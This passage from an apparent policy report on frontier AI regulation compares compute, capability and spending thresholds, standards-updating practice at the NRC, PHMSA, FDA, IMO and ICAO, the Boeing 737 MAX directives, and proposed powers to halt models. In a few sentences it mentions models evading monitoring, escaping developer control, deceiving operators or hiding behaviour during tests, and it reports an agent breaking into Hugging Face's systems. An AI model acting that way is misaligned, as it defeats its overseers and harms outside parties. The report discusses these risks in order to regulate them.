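Whether the compute threshold should keep falling depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to cover every model that could help someone make a weapon, they must lower it as training becomes more efficient, and the law will eventually reach quite small companies. If they want to cover only the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should follow the compute used to train those models, which can rise or fall. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than it used for its predecessor (Transformer, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). ARI takes the second view and would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle, then replace it with a definition based on capability.

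### Thresholds on capability, spending or the company

A capability threshold comes closest to what lawmakers care about, but it needs a measure that developers can't easily manipulate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he reports that its logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. He argues that perplexity is likely to stay informative while ordinary benchmarks become too easy. Unlike a compute threshold, it would also reflect most improvements in pretraining algorithms.

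Perplexity misses much of what happens after pretraining. Kaplan points out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would have restricted GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

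In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that companies also measure perplexity on different data and divide text into different units, which makes their figures hard to compare. A regulator could require one common dataset, but it would have to keep that text out of the models' training data.

Kaplan would instead combine several measures of the finished model, including its general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and its contribution to AI research. These measures are better suited to judging how dangerous a model is than to deciding whom the law covers. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it can't know these results until it has trained the model, and by then someone may have stolen the weights or the company may already be using the model internally. Khan also found that capability tests depend on methods that experts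 have not yet agreed on.

Spending is easier to audit than compute, and efficiency gains weaken a spending threshold less as long as developers spend the savings on more training. ARI's $100 million test doesn't provide this advantage, because a company must also cross the compute threshold. The two tests would work better if crossing either one were enough. Even then, a company could move costs into another budget, so the regulator would have to define which research, data and staff costs counted.

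Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the company would cover the exempt Claude models, because it applies to a developer's models regardless of how much compute each one used. The regulator could still excuse minor products from expensive tests. The main gap is that the law could miss a newcomer that reaches a dangerous capability cheaply, for instance by distilling someone else's model.

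It is probably best to identify companies by their spending on AI research and use capability tests to decide which of their models need the strictest safeguards. A compute threshold would serve mainly as an early warning. Any developer planning a training run above, say, 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have to notify the regulator, whatever its budget. If that number became outdated during a slow revision, the regulator would not be warned about some newcomers, but the large developers would still be covered.

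## Shorter routes for updating referenced standards

The FAA took a median of two and a half years to finish a significant rule. A regulator that cites dozens of standards, each with a new edition every few years, can't practically start the rulemaking process from scratch for each edition. US regulators of nuclear plants, pipelines and medical devices have therefore set up standing arrangements for updates, as have the countries that belong to the main shipping and aviation treaties.

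### Nuclear plants: a binding code with approved alternatives

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes one code for building and inspecting boilers and pressure vessels, and another for testing equipment at nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes particular editions of both binding by citing them in section 50.55a of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

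ASME issues a new edition of each code about every two years. NRC staff sit on the committees that write the codes, but the other members can outvote them. If the NRC has a serious concern about a provision, it adopts the edition with a condition, according to the NRC's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026). Some conditions make a provision stricter, and others exempt plants from a provision that has proved needlessly cautious. The NRC must justify leaving out any part of an edition. Since 1976 the commissioners have left routine updates to their staff, which removes one layer of approval.

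Each edition still needs a proposed rule, public comments and a final rule. The NRC adopted the 2021 and 2022 editions in August 2024 and proposed adopting the 2023 edition in February 2026. At that point it planned to publish the final rule in November, about three years after that edition came out, and had set no dates for the 2025 edition (NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026)).

The White House budget office accepts only one rulemaking at a time for each part of the Code of Federal Regulations, according to staff slides in NRC's *Rulemaking Plan on Revision of Inservice Testing and Inservice Inspection Program Update* (2021). If an AI regulator put all its standards in one part, a dispute over capability tests could hold up a routine security update. The regulator would do better to give each subject its own part.

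Between editions, ASME publishes code cases, which are voluntary alternatives to particular provisions. A code case might allow a new alloy or a different way to repair a pipe. The NRC reviews each one and lists those it accepts in three regulatory guides, sometimes with conditions. A fourth guide lists the ones it hasn't approved. Regulatory guides are normally only advice, but section 50.55a cites these three by revision number, so the NRC has to amend the rule to add a code case. The revisions it adopted in July 2024 replaced a set from March 2022.

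The NRC has since begun to approve uncontroversial code cases by direct final rule. Its staff had found that only one adverse comment in the previous three rulemakings concerned a code case without conditions. The NRC published the first such rule on 26 September 2025, and it took effect on 26 January 2026, about 16 months after the NRC began work on it.

To stop a direct final rule, a company has to raise more than a simple objection. The NRC's *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Unconditioned Code Cases* (2025) requires a "significant adverse comment", such as one that gives a reason serious enough to need a substantive answer. The NRC published a matching proposed rule the same day, so if it had received such a comment, it could have withdrawn the direct final rule and answered the comments in an ordinary final rule without asking for comments again.

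### How often plants must catch up

Operating plants don't have to follow a new edition as soon as the NRC adopts it. They used to update their inspection and testing programmes every ten years, to the latest edition in the rule. The NRC's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers Code Cases and Update Frequency* relaxed this in July 2024. A plant that uses the 2017 edition or a later one may now keep it for two inspection intervals in a row. Each interval can last up to 12 years and the plant may add a one-year extension, so the maximum is 25 years.

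NRC staff gave several reasons for the change. Each update costs about $1 million per reactor. Engineers discover new kinds of degradation in plant components much less often than they used to, and the last was a form of stress corrosion cracking in the early 2000s. ASME usually deals with a new problem first in a code case, which the NRC can make compulsory if it reveals a safety concern. Major changes to the codes also typically take more than a decade, so a plant that updates every ten years may find little new.

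The commissioners approved the plan two to one. In *Chairman Hanson's Comments on SECY-21-0029* (2021), the then chairman argued that the longer interval could even improve safety, because a plant has to adopt a recent edition to qualify for it. He also preferred it to abolishing compulsory updates, which the staff had proposed in 2000 and the commission had rejected. Commissioner Jeff Baran voted against the change because he thought the staff had presented "no convincing safety case" for it, according to Mondaq's *Commissioners Vote To Extend Inservice Inspection Surveillance Program*.

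Baran had a point about at least one of the reasons. The code changes slowly partly because ASME is slow to respond to known problems. The NRC wrote to plants about motor-operated valves in 1989, and the improved tests appeared in ASME's 2009 edition. Improved tests for air-operated valves took 17 years. The reason based on new discoveries is stronger, but it applies only to a mature technology. Researchers regularly find new ways to attack AI systems, so an AI regulator could not use that reason to justify long intervals between updates.

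The NRC has done worse at updating a standard outside this routine. Its rule requires that, in new designs, the electronics that safely shut down a reactor meet IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The NRC wrote the 1991 edition into the rule in 1999 and did not propose replacing it with the 2018 edition until December 2025.

Unlike the 1991 edition, the 2018 edition has a clause on common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several systems meant to back one another up. The lack of such a clause in the 1991 edition did less harm than it might have, because the NRC already had its own policy on the problem. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) would make only the first sentence of the clause binding and treat the rest as guidance, partly because the policy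 now allows methods that the clause omits.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting plants request alternatives to more of section 50.55a without needing a formal exemption, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

### Pipelines: many standards in one rule

PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator, cites more than 80 industry standards. It reviews new editions of many of them together, proposes the changes in one rule, takes comments on the whole package and publishes one final rule. This spares PHMSA from repeating the legal and economic paperwork for each standard.

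The procedure has not been quick. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2024), a batch rule from April 2024, covered all or parts of more than 20 standards, according to PHMSA's summary, and has a docket number from 2016. PHMSA (2025) updated another 19 in August 2025 under a docket number from 2020, and the changes took effect in January 2026. The docket numbers suggest that the two batches took about eight and five years. An edition published just after PHMSA has settled a batch's contents may have to wait for the next batch.

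Some cited documents are much older. In 2025, the rules for gas pipelines still cited a December 1989 report on calculating the remaining strength of corroded pipe. The rules for liquefied natural gas plants relied mainly on the 2001 edition of a fire-protection standard, NFPA 59A, which its publisher had revised several times since. A formula for corroded steel may stay valid for decades, but operators can't tell from the rules whether PHMSA has reviewed an old edition and chosen to keep it or just hasn't reviewed it yet. A regulator could fix this by publishing the date it last reviewed each citation.

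Litigation can also leave two editions of one standard in force. In the April 2024 rule, PHMSA declined to update a few references to one standard because opponents were challenging the regulations that contained them. It updated those references in July 2025, after the litigation ended (PHMSA (2025)). Until then, operators had to check which edition applied to each section of the same part of the rules.

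### Medical devices: a public list

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can update most of the standards it uses for medical devices without amending a rule. A 1997 statute lets it recognise all or part of a standard, which a manufacturer may then use to meet a requirement for its device. The manufacturer submits a declaration of conformity, which states that the device meets the standard. The FDA publishes changes to its list of recognised standards in the Federal Register and keeps the current version in an online database.

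A list is enough because using these standards is generally voluntary. The statute and the FDA's regulations set the binding requirements, such as showing before sale that a device is safe, and a standard offers one way to produce part of the evidence. FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number* (2024) describes the list as help for manufacturers who "elect to declare conformity". If the FDA adds or removes an edition, a manufacturer may have to change its evidence, but its legal duty stays the same. The accepted methods for small aeroplanes under Part 23 work in much the same way.

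The process begins when the FDA or an outside party proposes a standard. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the agency must decide on a written request within 60 days, and it can accept all, part or none of the standard. The database also shows standards that the FDA has decided to recognise, according to FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018). A new edition can therefore become usable within months if someone requests it promptly and the FDA agrees.

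When the FDA recognises a new edition, it often sets a date after which it will no longer accept declarations based on the old one. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, quotes an entry with a cut-off of 5 July 2026. A manufacturer could choose either edition until that day, and afterwards had to use the new one or provide other evidence. The FDA doesn't expect companies to resubmit devices it has already cleared.

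The FDA has sometimes had to reverse a change. In May 2014 it restored recognition of older editions of three radiology standards, including one on radiation protection in diagnostic X-ray equipment, and gave them a transition period (FDA (2014)). It had apparently dropped them before manufacturers were ready. The FDA could reverse the change with another notice, whereas the NRC or PHMSA would have had to amend a rule.

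The FDA follows the slower route when it wants a standard to bind everyone. Its quality management regulation for device makers now incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, an international standard. The agency proposed this change in February 2022 and published the final rule two years later. Companies had to comply from February 2026, almost ten years after the edition appeared. The FDA can update its voluntary list quickly because companies don't have to follow the standards on it, so that speed doesn't carry over to compulsory standards.

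### Shipping and aviation: silence counts as consent

Treaties are harder to update, because in principle a country must agree to each new obligation. Under the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), an amendment needed explicit acceptance from two-thirds of the member countries. The body now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted amendments six times between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to take effect. Few governments opposed them, but most had more urgent things to do than ratify a technical change, and each new member raised the number of acceptances required.

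A new version of SOLAS, adopted in 1974, reversed the default for most technical amendments by treating them as accepted unless enough countries object. This procedure is called tacit acceptance. An IMO committee first adopts the amendment by a two-thirds vote of the member countries present. Members then normally have two years to object, though the committee can shorten this to one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the members object, or if the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Otherwise it counts as accepted at the end of the period and takes effect six months later. A country that objects in time is not bound by it.

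| | 1960 convention | 1974 convention |
|---|---|---|
| What an amendment needs after adoption | Acceptance by two-thirds of members | No objection from more than a third of members, or from owners of half the world's tonnage |
| What a government's silence means | It has not accepted | It has accepted |
| Time from adoption to legal effect | Never, for the amendments of 1966 to 1973 | Usually at least 18 months |

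Tacit acceptance can be fast. After the attacks of September 2001, governments adopted a port and ship security code in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004. But the procedure did not help at first, because the 1974 convention that introduced it needed explicit acceptance and did not enter into force until 1980. A future AI treaty would therefore need to include tacit acceptance in its original text.

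The IMO now normally brings SOLAS amendments into force only once every four years. An amendment that just misses the deadline for one cycle can wait about five and a half years, unless the IMO treats it as urgent. Most of that delay is deliberate, so that shipowners can plan.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has used a similar method since the 1944 Chicago Convention created it. ICAO puts its technical standards in annexes, which its governing council can amend by a two-thirds vote. An amendment becomes effective after three months, or longer if the council chooses, unless a majority of member countries register disapproval. Countries then have until a later date to apply it. A country that can't comply must notify ICAO of how its practice differs from the standard, so the amendment can proceed even if some countries aren't ready.

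That flexibility can hide a lack of real compliance. In March 2003 ICAO's council adopted minimum proficiency levels in English and other languages used on the radio for pilots and air traffic controllers on international flights, to apply from March 2008. Many countries were going to miss the date, so ICAO's assembly agreed in 2007 to give them until March 2011 if they published plans for meeting the standard. The standard became law on time through tacit acceptance, but countries still had to train and test their pilots.

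National law is another obstacle, because these treaties bind countries, while shipowners and airlines usually answer to domestic rules. In 2015 the United Kingdom gave ministers the power to write shipping regulations that refer to a treaty text as amended from time to time. This is a dynamic reference, but a body of governments makes the changes, so the constitutional objection to handing power to a private committee is much weaker.

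### Choosing a route for AI requirements

| Arrangement | How it saves time | Usual lag from a new edition | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC code editions | Staff handle a routine series of rules | Two to three years to enter the rule, then up to 25 years before a plant must adopt it | Valve tests took 20 years to reach the ASME code |
| NRC code cases | Direct final rule if nobody is likely to object | About 16 months from the start of work, in the first such rule | A case that needs conditions still goes through ordinary rulemaking |
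| PHMSA batches | One rule updates about 20 standards | Often five years or more | Litigation left two editions of one standard in force |
| FDA list | No rule is needed, because the standards are voluntary | Possibly a few months | The FDA had to restore older radiology editions |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | Silence counts as consent | 18 months to about five and a half years from adoption | Most amendments wait for a four-year cycle |
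| ICAO annexes | Silence counts as consent, and countries can declare differences | A few months to become effective, and often years to apply | Many countries missed the date for language tests |

A list like the FDA's would suit capability testing best. The rule would require a developer to show, before it releases a model, that the model does not give people dangerous help with tasks such as making a biological weapon. The regulator would keep a list of tests it accepts as evidence, with the current version of each and a cut-off date for older versions. It could add a better test within weeks. If a listed test's questions leaked into training data, the regulator should remove the test immediately, because a transition period would let developers keep using a test that was no longer reliable.

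Device makers can choose among recognised standards, and frontier developers given the same choice would have an incentive to pick the easiest test. The rule should therefore put the burden of proof on the developer and let the regulator reject a passing result it finds unconvincing. It must also leave developers a real chance to use methods that aren't on the recognised list. If the regulator refused all of them, the list would in practice be a binding rule, and a court could strike down changes to it made without notice and comment.

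Weight security fits the nuclear arrangement better. Every developer needs the same minimum protection, and an inspector must be able to check it, so the regulator should name a specific edition of WS-1 in the rule. It could publish approved alternatives, as the NRC does with code cases. Once it had accepted one developer's design, others could use that design without justifying it again. The regulator would have to omit details that could help a thief from anything it published.

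The compulsory updates should come much more often than at nuclear plants, perhaps every year or two, since attackers' methods change quickly. An update that required new hardware would need a longer deadline, as it does for power grid companies. Updating standards in batches, as PHMSA does, would offer little benefit to a regulator with only a few standards. Tacit acceptance would be useful if several countries agreed on common security requirements and wanted to revise them without ratifying a new treaty each time.

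## Changing a requirement in an emergency

All of these routes are too slow when a product already in use turns out to be dangerous. In that case, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part that it has already approved. It typically issues a few hundred a year. Most are routine, such as an order for airlines to inspect a bracket for cracks.

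### How an airworthiness directive works

Under part 39 of title 14, the FAA can issue one of these directives only after finding that a product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. A fault caused by one careless mechanic would not normally qualify. Part 39 sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so a defect that threatens the two people in a light aeroplane can justify a directive.

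The FAA then decides how long it can wait. If the danger is developing slowly, the agency publishes a proposal and usually takes comments for 45 days. If the danger is more urgent, the agency uses the good cause exception to adopt the directive immediately and invites comments afterwards. In the most urgent cases, it sends an emergency directive straight to owners and operators, who must obey it as soon as they receive it, and publishes the directive in the Federal Register later.

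The manufacturer has often already written the repair instructions in a document called a service bulletin. US operators can generally treat a bulletin as advice until the FAA cites it in a directive by number, revision and date. If the two conflict, the directive prevails. The citation is a static reference, so operators can't switch to a later revision unless the FAA approves it.

Each directive sets a compliance time, which the FAA can express in days, flight hours or landings. A limit in landings suits a crack that grows with each landing, and a limit in days suits corrosion. The strictest deadline is "before further flight," which grounds the aircraft until someone has done the work. Every flight in breach of a directive is a separate violation.

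Anyone may propose an alternative method of compliance, meaning a different repair or deadline, and the FAA can approve it if it provides an acceptable level of safety. This helps owners who have modified their aircraft so much that the standard instructions no longer fit. When the FAA learns more or the manufacturer finds a better repair, the FAA can issue a new directive that names and replaces the old one.

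### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as a derivative of a 1967 design, under a rule that let Boeing meet some older requirements. The MAX had larger engines, mounted higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

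The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking for it. For the MAX, it delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing staff. In 2016 Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change.

Boeing assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted activation within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result but had not told the agency.

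On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive, citing Boeing's analysis of what a false sensor reading could do. It gave airlines three days to add to the flight manual a procedure telling pilots to recognise the symptoms and switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. The FAA called this an interim action. The directive required no change to the aircraft or its software, and it did not name MCAS.

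FAA staff then estimated, in December 2018, that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life if Boeing did not fix the software. They assumed that the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in a hundred would fail to handle the malfunction. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The pilots had switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser with the manual wheel. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

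China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA waited until 13 March, when the wreckage and refined satellite tracking data showed similarities between the two crashes. It grounded the fleet under a separate statutory power to issue emergency orders, which does not require it to specify a repair.

The grounding lasted 20 months. In August 2020 the FAA proposed a new directive and took comments for 45 days. In November it issued the final version and lifted the grounding.

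| Part of the directive | November 2018 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2018-23-51 | 2020-24-02, which replaces 2018-23-51 |
| Unsafe condition | A false reading from one sensor can cause repeated nose-down commands | The same |
| Required action | Revise the flight manual | Install new flight-control and display software, reroute some wiring, revise the flight manual, test the sensors and make a test flight |
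| Source of the instructions | Text printed in the directive | Text printed in the directive, and Boeing service bulletins such as 737-27-1318, Revision 2, dated 10 November 2020 |
| Deadline | Three days | Before further flight |
| Other methods | Allowed with the FAA's approval | Allowed with the FAA's approval |

The new software compares the two sensors' readings and does not activate MCAS if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It also activates MCAS only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can always overpower MCAS by pulling back on the control column.

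Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of a critical feature. It must also approve the employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties. Congress still let the FAA delegate, presumably because the agency could not do all the checking itself.

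### What the FAA did with partial evidence

The FAA was right to act before it knew why Flight 610 had crashed, and it acted quickly, within nine days. Its worse mistake was to keep relying in December on a measure it had called interim, despite its own alarming estimate. The first directive had no expiry date and did not state what evidence would lead to a grounding. An emergency order should include both, so that officials have to justify leaving it unchanged.

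The estimate was probably much too low. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 accidents would mean about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Between the first directive and the second crash, the fleet grew from about 250 aircraft to nearly 390 and accumulated roughly 110 aircraft-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that time would have been only about 1%. It is more likely that pilots found the malfunction harder to handle than FAA staff assumed, though the agency may have been very unlucky.

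The flight-manual procedure could only work if pilots recognised the malfunction and reacted correctly while several alarms sounded. Boeing had made a similar assumption when it designed MCAS, and the Lion Air crash was a reason to doubt it. The FAA could have tested the assumption with ordinary airline crews in simulators before relying on it for months. When an AI safeguard fails, the developer will usually have the best data and may be the only one able to write a quick fix, but the regulator should test for itself whichever assumption the failure has put in doubt.

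A mistaken grounding would also have been costly. The MAX crisis cost Boeing around $20 billion, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. This partly explains the FAA's reluctance, but less so after December 2018, when the agency could have required extra simulator training without grounding the plane.

### Halting a model today

The US government has already halted frontier models without a procedure designed to do so. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology company sued. Access stopped on 12 June and resumed on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's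 draft AI bill would let Washington block?* In August, ARI said the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria."

ARI, the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic would each replace this with a defined power. They differ mainly in how long officials can act before a judge becomes involved.

| | ARI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill |
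|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | Senior officials named in the statute | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request |
| How long officials can act alone | 72 hours, unless they go to court | Up to 45 days under a provisional order | Not at all |
| What they must show | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a full written finding | A near-term risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |

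### ARI's 72-hour order

Under ARI's plan, an order takes effect at once. It can stop a model's development, internal use or release, require specific safeguards, or withdraw a model from service. It lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it, in which case it stays in force while the court considers the request.

Three days is very little time to gather substantial evidence about a model that only its developer fully understands. FAA staff took about a month after the Lion Air crash to produce their estimate, and it was still poor. Under ARI's plan, however, the government only has to file its request within three days and can keep the model halted until the court rules. The plan's government examiners should also already know something about the model.

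However, the order would also lapse if the court failed to rule within a fixed period, whose length the blueprint does not specify. A dangerous model could therefore return to use because the court was slow. A legislature could set a deadline for the ruling but keep the order in force until the court rules.

### The FRONTIER Act's provisional order

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before completing a technical assessment. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate to wait. The order could restrict particular users or uses instead of halting the model. It would normally also cover modified copies and later models trained largely on the halted model's output, so that a developer could not avoid the order by releasing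 the same capabilities under another name.

The timetable is tight for the Secretary too. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, so a Secretary who took all the time allowed would have five days left to issue a final order. If the Secretary missed that date, the bill would not allow another provisional order on the same facts.

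A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. A developer can challenge the final order in court, but until that order is issued, it can challenge the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

Critics of this power, including Charlie Bullock of the legal research institute LawAI, worry that a president could use it to punish a company. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock counts the shutdown power among the provisions easiest to abuse, although he considers the FRONTIER Act stronger than Anthropic's draft. Forty-five days without ordinary court review could seriously damage a developer that had done nothing wrong.

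The bill includes several protections against this. The Secretary must prove the case at the hearing, send each order to Congress within three days and lift it once the danger has passed. The act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should prevent some improvised halts like the one in June, but an administration could still impose export controls and give a different reason for them.

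The opposite danger is that the Secretary never uses the power. The bill requires private verifiers to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but only the largest developers would have to hire these verifiers, and the Secretary would not have to act on a report. The FAA had the authority to ground the MAX in December 2018 but did not. A legislature should therefore probably require the Secretary to respond to each report in writing within a few days.

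Trahan has since revised the bill, but Hashim and colleagues report that the new version would still let the government block dangerous models. They add that under the SAFE AI Act, a rival discussion draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the draft's other measures would not begin for 18 months.

### Anthropic's draft and the judge's role

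Under the draft bill Anthropic gave to members of Congress, a court would decide whether to halt a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

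The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports objections from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use, and objects that the department would have to show why no alternative to an order would prevent the catastrophe. Because the draft would stop state courts from suspending a model on these grounds, he thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

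Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He compared the procedure to existing laws on urgent workplace and chemical dangers, under which officials ask a court to act quickly. He accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and said Anthropic would keep discussing it.

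The blogger replies that those laws deal with ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He would have the government halt the model first and argue about it in court afterwards. This is the stronger position when the harm could be irreversible and the halt is short. A wrongful three-day halt costs a developer some revenue, which the government could repay. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but will probably need longer if every technical question must be decided afresh.

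Distrust of the executive is still a reasonable motive for Anthropic's draft, and Bullock acknowledges that someone who takes safety seriously might share that distrust. Anthropic has an obvious interest here, because the government forced it to withdraw public access to two models in June. Its draft may not protect it much against a repeat. The government used export controls to force the withdrawal, and Cimino said the draft would not replace them.

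### Whether 50 deaths is the right threshold

Cimino said that Anthropic took its thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Part 39 has no such threshold. If it had required a threat to more than 50 people, the FAA could still have acted on the MAX but not on most light aircraft.

One objection is that serious incidents would fall below the thresholds. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. thezvi argues that the thresholds would not have covered this incident because it killed nobody and cost less than $1 billion. The objection is more convincing against incident-reporting rules than against the power to halt a model, because that power depends on the harm the model could cause next. A judge could treat a harmless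 escape as evidence that the next one might be catastrophic, but the department would have to prove that connection, and the high thresholds would make this harder.

All three proposals require an imminent danger or something close to it, which may be a bigger obstacle than the number of deaths. In December 2018 the FAA's figures implied many deaths over several decades but only about a 1% chance of a crash in the next four months. Boeing could have argued that the danger was not imminent, and a court might have agreed. A statute could avoid this problem by letting the regulator act on any unacceptable risk that could cause serious harm before an ordinary revision is complete.

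### When nobody knows how to repair the model

An airworthiness directive usually prescribes a repair that the manufacturer has already developed. An AI developer may have no such repair for a model that deceives its operators or helps people make weapons. More training might remove the behaviour or only teach the model to hide it during tests. The developer could block some requests, but someone might get round the block.

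Under the text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an order must describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, but the Secretary can issue the order even if no such action exists. In that case, the order works more like the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX than like an ordinary directive.

The MAX stayed on the ground until Boeing had a fix that satisfied the FAA, whereas an order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse unless the Secretary proved the danger again every 90 days, even if the developer had made no progress. Regular renewal protects developers from an order that stays in force only because the regulator has forgotten it, but when a danger has no known fix, it would be safer to make the developer show that the model has become safe. ARI's ordinary rules come closer to this. If the regulator and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or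 deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute.

A halt also has to be technically possible. If a developer has published a model's weights, an order can stop the developer from distributing them but can't retrieve copies that others have already downloaded. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down models they run on their own servers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

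Other AI dangers have a known repair, and for these a regulator could copy Part 39 more closely. If researchers found a flaw in a type of key hardware that WS-1 allows, the regulator could order every developer to replace it within ten days, accept equally effective alternatives, and withdraw the order once the rule cited a corrected revision of WS-1. The emergency powers in the three proposals would not suit this case, because they require evidence of an imminent and severe danger. A legislature should add a separate power to order urgent repairs, with a lower threshold and a comment period after the order is issued.

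## Deciding which version applies to existing and modified models

When a regulator cites a new revision of WS-1, it must also decide which models the revision covers. A developer may have one model in training, another in use by its own staff and several released publicly, all protected under the old revision. Aviation regulators face the same decision whenever they tighten a design rule, because manufacturers can build one type of aircraft for decades and airlines can fly each aircraft for decades more.

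### How the FAA fixes the rules for a new design

A manufacturer with a new design applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves the design. Section 21.17 of title 14, in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2026), generally requires the design to meet the rules in effect on the day of the application. These requirements, each identified by amendment number, form the certification basis. If the FAA tightens a rule a year later, the manufacturer can normally continue to follow the old version. It may choose to meet a newer amendment, but must then also meet any others that the FAA finds directly related.

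This protection expires with the application, which lasts five years for airliners and other transport-category aircraft and three years for most other products, unless the FAA agrees at the start that the project needs longer. A manufacturer that runs out of time can apply again or ask for an extension. With an extension, it must meet the rules in force on a new date it chooses, no more than five (or three) years before the FAA issues the certificate. For example, an airliner project that began in January 2020, received an extension and was certified in July 2027 would have to meet the rules of July 2022 or later.

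When the FAA writes special conditions for a design with a novel feature, they become part of that design's certification basis. The FAA has proposed modernising the airliner rules so that fewer projects need special conditions, according to the US Department of Transportation. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* reports that reviews for special conditions can require extra data and analysis before the certification basis is settled. Frontier models change so quickly that an AI regulator would probably need special conditions often, at least at first.

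### When a modified aircraft must meet newer rules

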